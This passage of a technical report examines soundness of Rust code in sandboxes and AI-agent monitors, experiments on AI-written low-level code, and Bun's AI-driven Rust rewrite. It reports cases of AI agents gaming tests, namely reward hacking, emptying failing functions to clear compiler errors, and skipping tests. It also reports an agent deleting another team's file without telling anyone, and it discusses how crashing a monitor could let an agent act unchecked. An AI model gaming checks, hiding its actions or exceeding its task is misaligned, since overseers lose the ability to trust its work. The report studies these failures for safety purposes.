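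By mid-November, stack.watch had counted 62 Wasmtime vulnerabilities in 2026, up from three in 2025. As with the burst of advisories from Rudra, the increase probably reflects much more searching, and many of the new entries are minor.

### Virtual machine monitors

A virtual machine monitor runs a whole guest operating system on a shared computer and imitates the disks, network cards and other devices that the guest expects. Cloud companies rely on it to isolate their customers from one another. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that such a program needs unsafe code because it has to use raw pointers to deal with hardware.

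Anthropic's report of 7 April describes a flaw that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found in a production monitor. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in one of its unsafe operations. A malicious guest could make the monitor write outside the intended block of the host process's memory. This broke the invariant that any write on the guest's behalf stays within bounds. The guarantee that a guest cannot change its host's memory depended on that invariant. Crashing the host would have been easy, but the model failed to produce a working exploit that went further. Anthropic did not name the project because it had no fix yet, and did not disclose whether it was written in Rust.

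On the same day, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a similar flaw in Firecracker, its virtual machine monitor written in Rust. A guest and Firecracker exchange data through queues in memory, which the guest configures before activating the device. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest could change that configuration after activation and cause an out-of-bounds write. Firecracker had apparently relied on the settings staying the same. The guest could crash the monitor or, under further conditions, perhaps run its own code on the host. The affected feature is off by default, and no AWS service was vulnerable.

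The AWS and Anthropic announcements may describe different flaws. AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw it described, but neither company says in its announcement that the two are the same, and AWS already had a fix on the day that Anthropic described its flaw as unpatched.

### Sound code that enforces the wrong rule

All these sandbox escapes end with an access to memory that should have been out of reach. Other flaws let a program past a boundary without any invalid memory access, because sound code enforces the wrong policy or applies the right policy to the wrong thing.

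Firecracker has also had a flaw of this kind. Before it starts, a fully privileged program called the jailer sets up a restricted environment for it. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes how the jailer on ARM64 wrote to a file and then changed the file's owner without checking that the path still led to the right file. A link in the restricted directory could redirect both operations to a file elsewhere. The invariant was about file names, so neither Miri nor a soundness proof would have detected the flaw.

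Several of Wasmtime's advisories from October and November belong in the same group. In one, a library mishandled certain links, so on some systems a guest with permission to write in one directory could read and write any file the host could. In another, the host's filter for forbidden web headers did not check headers that arrive after the message body. In a third, a guest could change a network address after the host checked it but before the data was sent. The April flaw in Cranelift was the same mistake with memory addresses, where the host checked one address and used another.

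The largest collection of such faults comes from uutils, a Rust rewrite of the basic Linux commands. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reviews 44 vulnerabilities that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, disclosed in April 2026. In the largest group, a command checked a path and then acted on it, leaving time in between for someone to change where the path led. The `chmod` command had a safeguard against changing permissions on the entire system, but it compared the path with the text `/` and missed other ways of writing the same location. The worst bug was in `chroot`, which entered a directory tree that an attacker might control before looking up a user's name. The lookup could then run the attacker's code with full privileges. The fix was to look up the name before entering the directory tree.

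A policy fault leaves the language's other guarantees intact, so the damage should be limited to what the faulty program has permission to do. That limit gives little protection if the program has permission to do everything. The two kinds of fault are also not fully separate on Linux, because the system presents each process's memory as a special file. In *Counterexamples in Safe Rust*, Hassnain and Stanford (2024) used ordinary file operations on that file to overwrite the process's own memory, including the size recorded in a `Vec`. The compiler accepted the code because Rust treats opening and writing files as safe.

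This breaks the assumption that memory changes only in ways the ownership rules permit, an assumption on which every other guarantee in the program depends. Rust's documentation has treated the special file as out of scope since 2022, saying that the language's guarantees "only cover what the program itself can do". That limit is reasonable for a programming language, but not for a sandbox built on one. Hassnain and Stanford tried five analysis tools, including Miri, on their two file examples, and none clearly detected the problem. A team that accepts any extension that contains no `unsafe` code therefore still needs the operating system to control which files the extension can open.

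### What a memory-safe language protects in a monitor

A monitor for an AI agent reads the agent's messages, compares each requested action with a policy, and passes the approved ones to the operating system. Rust helps most with reading the messages, because hostile data arrives there. The audit of uutils found no buffer overflows, uses of freed memory or data races, while the older C versions of the same commands had errors such as heap overflows as recently as 2025. corrode, a Rust consultancy, has an interest in the comparison, but it acknowledges that the audit might have missed some memory bugs.

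Safe Rust provides part of this protection by panicking instead of making an invalid access, and the panic may bring down the whole program. Of the 14 Wasmtime advisories dated 29 October, ten describe only ways to crash the host. A crash is clearly better than corrupted memory in a text editor, but in a monitor that depends on whether the agent can carry on working while the monitor is down. If it can, a message that crashes the monitor has the same effect as permission, so the agent's actions should have to wait until the monitor is running again.

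Private fields protect the monitor's own records, such as its list of approved actions, from other safe code but not from unsafe code in the same process, as Sesame's leaked homework shows. A plug-in or logging library with unsafe code could expose or alter the records without causing any undefined behaviour. Running the monitor and the agent in separate processes is therefore safer. The monitor also needs its own unsafe code to call C libraries or hardware, and errors in that code can defeat its other protections. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime provides unsound API access to a WebAssembly shared linear memory* records that Wasmtime itself once had an unsound function in its public interface.

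All of this runs on an operating system written mostly in C. Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code and the output of AI agents in Firecracker, and in August 2026 it offered rewards for breaking out. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed an escape from guest to host on 3 October and attributed it to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that Firecracker uses to run virtual machines. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo, the researcher who found the flaw, traced it to the kernel's networking code instead. Neither account places the flaw in Firecracker's own code, and a monitor with no unsafe code would still have depended on the same kernel.

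## Experiments on low-level code written by AI

Researchers need controlled studies to measure how often AI models make the kinds of mistakes that cause sandbox failures, because a list of past failures can't show that rate. In these studies, they collect code from AI models and check it systematically. The results depend heavily on the checking method, which can even reverse the comparison between AI models and people.

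### Four checks on the same C++ programs

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected 8,918 C++ programs written for 851 programming-contest problems. Human contestants wrote 1,695 of them. The rest came from three AI models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), LLaMA 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 Coder (32 billion).

The researchers ran the contests' public tests, then repeated them with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. They also used two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program. The fourth check was ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which covers every possible input but limits how many rounds of each loop it follows, here to ten.

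| Result | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every public test | 19% | 75% |
| Flagged by cppcheck | 38% | 45% |
| Flagged by clang-tidy | 30% | 59% |
| Flagged by a sanitizer | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| Flagged by ESBMC | 57% | 60% |

The test and sanitizer rows cover programs that ran at least one test. The paper's headline sanitizer figures, 9.3% and 2.6%, also count programs that had no tests to run. The last row covers the 40% of programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict.

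The AI-written code looks no worse than the human code under static analysis, but much worse under sanitizers. Most warnings from cppcheck, the static analyzer, concern code quality, and longer programs get more of them. A sanitizer report is better evidence because the violation occurred when the program ran. Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a sanitizer report were about twice as high for AI-written programs as for human-written ones, after adjusting for the difficulty of each problem and the share of tests passed.

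ESBMC's results point slightly the other way, partly because it assumes a program may receive any input. It flagged one of Gemma's programs for calculating *n* − 1, which overflows only if *n* is the lowest number an integer can hold. In another Gemma program, a counter overflowed after more than two billion loop iterations. ESBMC stopped after ten iterations and reported no violation, but a sanitizer caught the overflow in three of the eight tests. Of the programs that ran a test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. They agreed on only 120 of the flagged programs.

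The most common sanitizer finding, signed integer overflow, is undefined behaviour in C++ but not in Rust. Heap buffer overflows, which are reads or writes past a heap buffer, matter more for unsafe Rust. AddressSanitizer reported them in 2.4% of the AI-written programs that compiled, compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones.

The comparison is harsh on the AI models because the contests had accepted all the human solutions, while the AI-written programs were first attempts. Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 by AI models (1.8%) and 27 of 748 by people (3.6%). The AI models rarely passed, so their 764 programs may mostly solve easy problems, and their lower rate doesn't show that AI-written code is safer. But a team that throws away failing code would see a rate far below 15.5%. These three AI models are also far weaker than the leading ones of late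 2026, and the researchers make no claim about those.

### A bounds check that only the callers make

Contest programs are short and self-contained, so they reveal little about how AI models divide responsibility between functions. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in larger AI-written systems, in which public functions read or write bytes without bounds checks, but every existing caller happens to use them safely.

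Their example is a function adapted from VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C written with substantial help from AI models. The researchers invented a packet parser that calls it. The version below rewrites the function as a loop and replaces their parser with a shorter one.

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {      // no bounds check
    uint32_t n = 0;
    for (int i = 3; i >= 0; i--)
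        n = n << 8 | p[i];
    return n;
}

uint32_t first_value(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (len < 12) return 0;                // the caller checks
    return read_u32(buf + 8);
}
```

`read_u32` combines four bytes into one number. `first_value` checks that a message has at least 12 bytes before reading the four that start at position 8.

| Call | Message length | Bytes read |
|---|---|---|
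| `first_value(buf, 12)` | 12 | 8 to 11, all inside the message |
| `first_value(buf, 10)` | 10 | none, because the check fails |
| `read_u32(buf + 8)` | 10 | 8 to 11, two of them past the end |

The program works because no existing code makes the third call. The invariant that `p` points to four readable bytes depends entirely on the callers, and a new caller could break it without changing `read_u32`.

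As with `checksum`, this division of work is normal in C but unsound in a Rust function that isn't marked `unsafe`:

```rust
pub fn read_u32(b: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    let p = b.as_ptr() as *const u32;
    u32::from_le(unsafe { p.read_unaligned() })
}
```

The call `read_u32(&[1, 2])` contains no unsafe code but reads two bytes past the end of the array. The function should either check the length or be marked `unsafe`. Miri and the sanitizers would report nothing if the tests used only the existing callers.

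Sun and colleagues' tool uncovers the hidden conditions in such functions by having an AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6) propose what each function requires and a model checker test the proposal. For `read_u32`, the AI model first proposed only that the pointer must not be null. The checker found a counterexample with fewer than four readable bytes, and the AI model then added the requirement that four bytes be readable. An added requirement can hide a real bug by excluding the input that triggers it, so the tool tests whether existing callers already meet each new requirement. Sun and colleagues don't count how often AI models write functions with hidden conditions.

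In 600 VibeOS functions, the tool found 21 bugs that the researchers confirmed by reading the source. These bugs were in 13 functions. A rival tool, FM-Agent, found 20 bugs in 20 functions. Only four functions were on both lists, so together the tools found bugs in 29, or about 5%. The small overlap suggests that many more bugs remain, although the tools tend to find different kinds of bug. Some of the bugs do not involve memory.

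Sun and colleagues also confirmed seven defects in Claude's C Compiler, about 50,000 lines of Rust written mostly with AI. They used Kani, a model checker for Rust that reports panics and arithmetic overflow as well as memory errors, so these seven are not necessarily soundness bugs.

### Safe Rust interfaces to C libraries

*Crustify* provides more direct evidence about unsafe Rust, because recent AI models wrote thousands of lines of it for the project. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote smaller parts, and Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed the early ones. The team stopped using the GPT models because their safeguards kept interrupting work on tests for memory errors.

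With one developer supervising, the AI models wrote safe interfaces to about 42% of the public functions and types in libgit2, a version-control library, and 43% of those in ffmpeg, which processes audio and video. Each project took 50 to 60 hours and cost a little over $2,000.

The team made the hardest design decisions itself rather than leaving them to the AI models. It supplied a library of building blocks with one strict rule, which is never to create an ordinary Rust reference to memory that C code may also be using. This prevents bugs like the one in `flate2`, where a new exclusive reference invalidated a pointer that C had kept. When what a C function does depends on how it is called, the AI models write several Rust functions for it. For example, callers of ffmpeg's `av_dict_set` use a flag to choose whether the function takes ownership of their strings. A single safe Rust function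 could not express both cases, so each needs its own function, with types the compiler can check.

| Measure | libgit2 | ffmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Public functions left unsafe by choice | 42 of 2,663 (1.6%) | 11 of 2,637 (0.4%) |
| Share of non-test code in unsafe blocks | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Rust lines that the tests execute | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| C lines that the tests execute | 46.0% | 67.2% |
| Tests that Miri can run | 598 of 2,064 | 700 of 2,694 |
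| Undefined behaviour reachable from safe code, found in review | 6 | 4 |
| Undefined behaviour from correct use of unsafe functions, found in review | 2 | 9 |

The first row leaves out functions that have to be unsafe, such as those that turn a raw C pointer into a Rust object. The ffmpeg column's count of C lines covers only libavutil, the one library of ffmpeg's seven that the team had wrapped so far.

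A low share of unsafe public functions makes an interface convenient, but it isn't evidence of soundness, because wrongly declaring a function safe also lowers the share. The ten bugs reachable from safe code are better evidence about soundness. In one, safe code could insert a SHA-256 identifier into a repository that uses the shorter SHA-1 identifiers, and the C code then wrote past the end of a heap buffer. The interfaces have 1,015 public functions that wrap a C function, so the reviewers found about one soundness bug per hundred such functions.

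The reviewers were also AI models, and they counted undefined behaviour only if they could write a program that reproduced it. They found these bugs after the code had passed its own tests and the sanitizers. The tests had executed almost every line of the Rust code without triggering the bugs. The code's purpose is to call C, but Miri could run only the tests that never do so, which were less than a third of the total.

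The team also ran its AI reviewers on `git2-rs`, the human-written interface to libgit2. In about 1.4 hours and for $44, the reviewers examined 19 of its 64 source files and found 25 bugs that let safe code cause undefined behaviour. This count can't be fairly compared with the six bugs in the AI-written interface, because the AI-written code had already passed the sanitizers before review, while the maintainers of `git2-rs` run neither sanitizers nor Miri in their automatic tests. `git2-rs` may also cover more of libgit2. The AI models had probably seen `git2-rs` in training, so the AI-written interface may be partly based on it. The result is a good reason to run sanitizers, but it doesn't show whether humans or AI models write better unsafe code.

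### Translating C to Rust

Unlike an interface, which leaves the C code in place, translation replaces it with Rust. If the new program contains no unsafe code, the compiler checks its memory safety. Some projects, including *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), aim for translations without unsafe code. But *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that AI models may use unsafe code to get past the compiler's safety checks.

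According to *Crustify*, most translation projects check the Rust version by running the C program's existing tests on it. Others generate new tests that compare the two versions. *RustAssure* (2025) uses differential symbolic testing, which compares the two versions by symbolic execution.

All these methods measure equivalence, which is a different property from soundness. A faithful Rust translation of `read_u32` would return the same number as the C original on every input that the existing callers supply and still be unsound. Comparing the two versions on inputs that cause undefined behaviour in C doesn't help either, because C doesn't define the right result for those inputs.

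As a measure of safety, translation projects usually count the raw pointers, or the lines or tokens of unsafe code, that remain in the whole program. The counts are hard to compare because the projects count different things. They can also improve while the code gets worse:

```rust
// Before: the caller must write "unsafe"
pub unsafe fn at(p: *const i32, i: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *p.add(i) }
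}

// After: one "unsafe" fewer, and unsound
pub fn at(p: *const i32, i: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *p.add(i) }
}
```

The first version explicitly leaves the check to its callers. The second does the same thing, but safe code can pass it any address. An AI model told to reduce unsafe code could make this edit in every file, and all the equivalence tests would still pass.

*Crustify*'s own measure is better because it counts the unsafe functions and raw pointers that users of the library can reach, but it doesn't distinguish sound functions from unsound ones. The team knew of no earlier C-to-Rust project that had run a similar combination of Miri and sanitizers on translated code.

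### When the author works to pass the tests

Tests cover a sample of what a program might have to do. Their results are good evidence of how it handles other cases if the author wrote the code without aiming at that sample. AI models usually have access to the tests, run them and revise the code until it passes.

Suppose that half of all first drafts are sound, and that the tests catch 80% of the unsound ones. Of 100 drafts, the 50 sound ones and 10 unsound ones pass, so a draft that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. If the author then revises the other 40 until they pass, the tests report 100 passes out of 100 however the revisions were made. But 90 of the programs are sound if each revision repairs the underlying fault, and only 50 are if each repairs just the case in the test.

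A test that calls `checksum(&d, 4)` on a three-byte array would fail under Miri. The programmer could fix this by comparing `len` with the array's real length, or by rejecting the number 4. Few programmers would do the second on purpose, but AI models do comparable things fairly often. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents based on six leading AI models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. When many agents share a codebase, they may therefore imitate a bad shortcut in one file when they write the next.

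Telling AI models not to cheat only partly prevents cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33% to 8.5%, but an instruction not to cheat made four of the models cheat more.

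The rate also varies widely between AI models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 AI models cheated in 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

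| AI model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios did not test unsafe code. Gray Swan describes them as ordinary tasks and keeps the details private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The figures are a reason to choose an AI model carefully, but 0.8% is not the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra hides a soundness bug. An AI model can also write unsound code by mistake, which these scenarios don't measure.

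Cheating on unsafe Rust could be hard to recognise. Adding the line `#[cfg_attr(miri, ignore)]` above a test makes Miri skip it, and there is often a good reason to do so, such as a call to a C function. *Crustify*'s final BorrowSanitizer run on the libgit2 interface left out 16 tests, four of them because they would have caused false alarms. Nothing suggests that these exclusions were dishonest, but skipping a test could also hide a real fault, so a reviewer has to check the reason for each exclusion.

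### The missing human baseline

None of these experiments shows whether AI models write unsafe Rust better or worse than people do. Mahmud and colleagues gave people and AI models the same problems, but the code was in C++, the models were weak, and the problems involved no interfaces for other programmers to use. *Crustify* used strong models and real libraries, but it compared the models' code with human code written at another time, with other tools and for a different part of the library. Sun and colleagues looked for bugs in AI-written and human-written programs, but the two sets of programs do different things.

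A matched study would have experienced Rust programmers and current AI models build the same interfaces, with the same tools and a similar chance to revise. Reviewers would then look for soundness bugs without knowing who wrote the code. Both groups' code would have to be finished, because comparing a person's polished release with an AI model's first draft would repeat the problem with the contest programs.

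If AI models failed to contain their unsafe code 6% of the time, twice the 3% rate that Qin and colleagues found for people, such a study would need about 750 functions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if functions by the same author tended to share faults, which is likely when one AI model writes hundreds of them. Qin's team read 650 such functions, so the work is feasible.

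The experiments also stop when the code is finished, so they don't test later edits. Jung's `evil` method and the change from `<` to `<=` were both edits that broke sound code. An AI model that writes a sound library may still break it later, when someone asks for a new feature and the invariant is recorded only in a comment, or not at all. *Crustify*'s AI models record who owns each pointer and which function must free it, and its reviewers found errors in about 1% or less of these records. They also found that 3% to 4% of the pointers had no record, so later edits involving those pointers could not have been checked against one.

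## AI-written systems code in use

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, offers some evidence of how AI-written Rust fares once people depend on it and AI models keep editing it. In May 2026, Bun's founder used AI models to translate it into Rust from Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. The new version passed every existing test, but the day after the team adopted it, a bug report showed that safe Rust code could make it read freed memory.

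### Who rewrote Bun, and why

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced in December 2025 that it was buying Bun to speed up work on Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs on Bun. In the fullest account of the rewrite, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's founder Jarred Sumner (2026) discloses that Sumner and others on the Bun team work at Anthropic and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. Anthropic therefore made the AI model, owned the program, employed the engineer who led the rewrite and was a major user of the result. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, argues for caution because a successful rewrite supports Anthropic's large valuation.

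Bun's last Zig release fixed a long list of memory errors. Many occurred because a user's JavaScript code could run in the middle of one of Bun's operations and free or resize the data that the operation was using. The team already ran AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock, but these methods find a mistake only after someone has written it. Sumner wanted a compiler that would reject many such mistakes.

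| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Lines added by the rewrite | 1,009,272 |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days (3 to 14 May) |
| Copies of Claude working at once | about 64 at the peak |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | about $165,000 |
| Tests run on Linux | 60,624, containing 1,386,826 checks |

Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers about a year. heise's *AI Porting* quotes him telling critics on 5 May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", but the code was in Bun's main branch nine days later.

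### How the AI models worked

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. Zig has no lifetimes, so other copies of Claude traced how the program used the fields of Bun's data structures and proposed lifetimes for them. Two more copies reviewed each proposal.

For each Zig file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the code called libuv, a C library, to close a pipe and passed it a pointer to the pipe's memory. libuv closes the pipe a little later, but Rust would have freed the memory at the end of the current block. libuv would then have used freed memory and freed it a second time. The code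 compiled, but a reviewer caught the error before the merge. Qin and colleagues had found the same mistake in human-written Rust.

After a reorganisation of the code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the AI models used as a task list. Some models emptied the functions that did not compile, which removed the errors without doing the work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both problems stopped within hours.

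Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the team could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner merged the Rust code once every test passed on six platforms, after checking that none had been skipped. These results are strong evidence that the two versions behave alike in the situations the tests cover. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one, the Zig code had a check that also added a file to a list, and it ran in every build. The port turned the check into a `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from release builds, so the released program stopped adding the file.

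Another regression shows a benefit of Rust. An AI model had left in a temporary number that made a list of file names too small, and real projects filled the list. This exposed an off-by-one error copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version had its bounds checks turned off and would have written past the end of the list, but the Rust version panicked.

The tests were written in TypeScript, which made them very useful for the translation. But however many there were, they could not establish soundness, because they could reach Bun's internal Rust functions only through the calls that Bun already makes, and so could not cover new Rust code calling those functions.

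### The PathString bug

The bug report, issue 30719 in Bun's public bug list, appeared on 15 May and concerned `PathString`, a type for file paths. A `PathString` stores the address and length of some text but does not own the memory that contains it. The version below keeps the address and length in separate fields, but Bun packs them together to save space.

```rust
pub struct PathString {
    ptr: *const u8,
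    len: usize,
}

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(s: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { ptr: s.as_ptr(), len: s.len() }
    }

    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
    }
}

fn main() {
    let buffer = Box::new(*b"/tmp/a.ts");
    let path = PathString::init(&*buffer);
    drop(buffer);                       // frees the nine bytes
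    println!("{:?}", path.slice());     // reads them anyway
}
```

Suppose the buffer is at address 2000. `init` stores 2000 and 9. `drop` frees the buffer, but `path` still contains both numbers, and `slice` turns them back into a reference to memory that may now belong to something else. `main` causes this without any unsafe code, so `PathString` is unsound. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the same sequence in the original report, including the call to `from_raw_parts`.

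The compiler accepts the program because nothing in the signatures or the type `PathString` connects a `PathString` to `buffer`, which owns the bytes. When a method takes `&self` and returns a reference without naming a lifetime, Rust treats the result as valid for as long as the borrow of `self`. In `main`, `path` still exists when the program calls `slice`, so the borrow checker reports no error. The following version adds the missing connection to `buffer`.

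```rust
pub struct PathString<'a> {
    bytes: &'a [u8],
}

impl<'a> PathString<'a> {
    pub fn init(s: &'a [u8]) -> PathString<'a> {
        PathString { bytes: s }
    }

    pub fn slice(&self) -> &'a [u8] {
        self.bytes
    }
}
```

Here `'a` is the time during which the borrowed bytes are valid. The signature of `init` now requires that a `PathString` not outlive them. The compiler rejects the line `drop(buffer)` because the next line uses `path`, which still borrows from `buffer`. This version needs no unsafe code. Bun could also keep its packed format and get the same protection by adding a marker field that takes up no memory.

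The person who reported the bug complained that Bun's code failed basic Miri checks. Miri did flag the short demonstration, but only because that code frees the buffer too early, so the result does not show that Bun itself ever read freed memory this way.

The team's fix made `init` an unsafe function and documented that the buffer must outlive the `PathString`. Adding a lifetime instead would have affected about 70 call sites. The compiler still can't check that the buffer lasts long enough, but anyone adding a call must now write `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. The compiler would accept the simplified `init` without the keyword, as it would `set_len` in the standard library. The fix improves the code but raises Bun's count of unsafe code, which is another reason not to treat a lower count as progress.

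### Porting first and repairing later

Sumner argues that a literal translation kept the risk manageable. If the Rust code follows the Zig code closely, a reviewer can compare them side by side, and programmers who know the old version can maintain the new one. Redesigning the program at the same time would have made it hard to tell an intended change from a mistake. A rewrite by hand would have meant a year without other improvements, and a gradual one would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. Sumner planned to reduce the unsafe code and adopt more typical Rust after the first stable release.

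This is a good argument for copying Zig's pointers, but it doesn't explain why safe code could call `init`. A Zig function that takes a pointer guarantees nothing about what happens if the memory becomes invalid. Translating it into a safe Rust function adds a guarantee the original didn't have. A literal port could have marked every such function `unsafe` at first, then removed the keyword from each one once someone had established that it was sound. The code would have been uglier and the count of unsafe functions much higher, but the count would have been accurate.

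Bun had other functions like `PathString`. Its *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI models generated a week after the merge, lists 13,365 unsafe blocks and sets out eight steps to deal with them. The first step, fixing the safe functions that are "wrong today", would not lower the count. The other seven would turn about 9,300 blocks into safe code and leave about 4,000, many of them calls to C or C++. The audit counts a block as fixed only if safe code can no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so a wrapper that merely hides the condition does not qualify.

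Deno, another JavaScript runtime, had roughly 3,000 unsafe blocks in 450,000 lines, about half Bun's density. The comparison is a little unfair to Bun because, as its developers point out, Deno keeps its connection to the JavaScript engine in a separate project. Most of Bun's planned clean-up had yet to happen by 8 July. It still had about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, and unsafe blocks covered about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%.

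Bun will always need more unsafe code than most Rust programs, because it shares memory with JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine that runs JavaScript. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a narrower project, in which AI helped rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. An image decoder mostly turns one set of bytes into another, so it has less reason to share memory with code in other languages. A team can also replace one library without changing the rest of its program.

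### Repairs since the merge

Some later repairs fixed faults that were easier to reach than the one in `PathString`. Bun's function for reading files could return text in UTF-16, a format that uses two-byte units. The Rust code read the file into an array of single bytes and then relabelled it as an array of two-byte numbers. The two kinds of array have different alignment requirements, and Rust requires a program to free memory with the same alignment it used to request it. The relabelling therefore caused undefined behaviour in a function that ordinary JavaScript programs can call, even if the function usually returned the right text. The new code copies the bytes into a properly aligned array.

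Two pull requests (proposed changes to the code) address lifetimes. One gives Bun's type for HTTP headers a lifetime parameter, the same repair that would have fixed `PathString` fully. This required edits in four other files. In one of them, the program was replacing a set of headers with a new set that still borrowed from the old one, so the pull request changed it to make a copy first. The other pull request fixes a use-after-free in Bun's development server, where the code stored a reference to text that belonged to a temporary object and read it after the object was gone. The fix moves the text itself into the place that held the reference, and also removes four hand-written `Send` and `Sync` declarations.

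Sumner reports that by July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review, run Miri on a growing part of the code, and begun fuzzing every parser in Bun. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed. These are more checks than most projects make, but Miri can't run the parts of Bun that depend on JavaScriptCore, and parsers are only one part of a runtime.

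### In production

Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, a month after the bug report and two months before the first stable release. Sumner writes that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (Willison, 2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new version was in use. Willison searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

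Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on the new Bun, also had good results. It found the code easier to contribute to than the old version, and the compiler had flagged real problems even where the code did not look much like normal Rust. But it warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on 20 August, with fixes for more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) followed in October with another port, a type checker originally written in Go, which passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

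Months of uneventful use are good evidence that the rewrite works for ordinary purposes, but much weaker evidence that it is sound. Bun partly functions like a monitor, though it is not a sandbox, because any check that Claude Code itself makes on an AI model's actions runs on Bun. Memory corruption in Bun could therefore defeat the check even if its rules were right.

### How much of the code AI models write

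AI models kept working on Bun after the translation. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted about 15,800 commits (recorded changes) by an automated account called robobun, 1,600 by a formatting bot and 790 by Sumner over a month shortly before the stable release. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", while six months earlier they came from people prompting Claude.

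Lockwood found 1,277 open pull requests from robobun on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. The backlog grew by about 67 a day, net of those merged or closed, which is too fast for any small team to read the changes closely. Many of the pull requests may be minor or duplicates. Lockwood and Piirainen are both critics of the rewrite, but anyone can check the counts.

This volume makes soundness more important for Bun's internal functions. Nobody outside the project calls `PathString::init`, so the danger comes from later edits within the project. When a few people who know the code make a few changes a day, an unwritten rule about buffers may survive for years. With thousands of automated changes a month, an AI model will eventually write a call that breaks the rule. It's much better if the compiler rejects that call, or at least requires the word `unsafe`.

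Bun may be an extreme case, but its owner, Anthropic, works in a similar way. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure covers all kinds of code, so the share for sandboxes and monitors could be higher or lower. It also doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the code. Still, with AI models writing so much of its code, Anthropic would have to make a deliberate exception to stop them from writing the code used to contain AI models.

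### Who should write soundness-critical code

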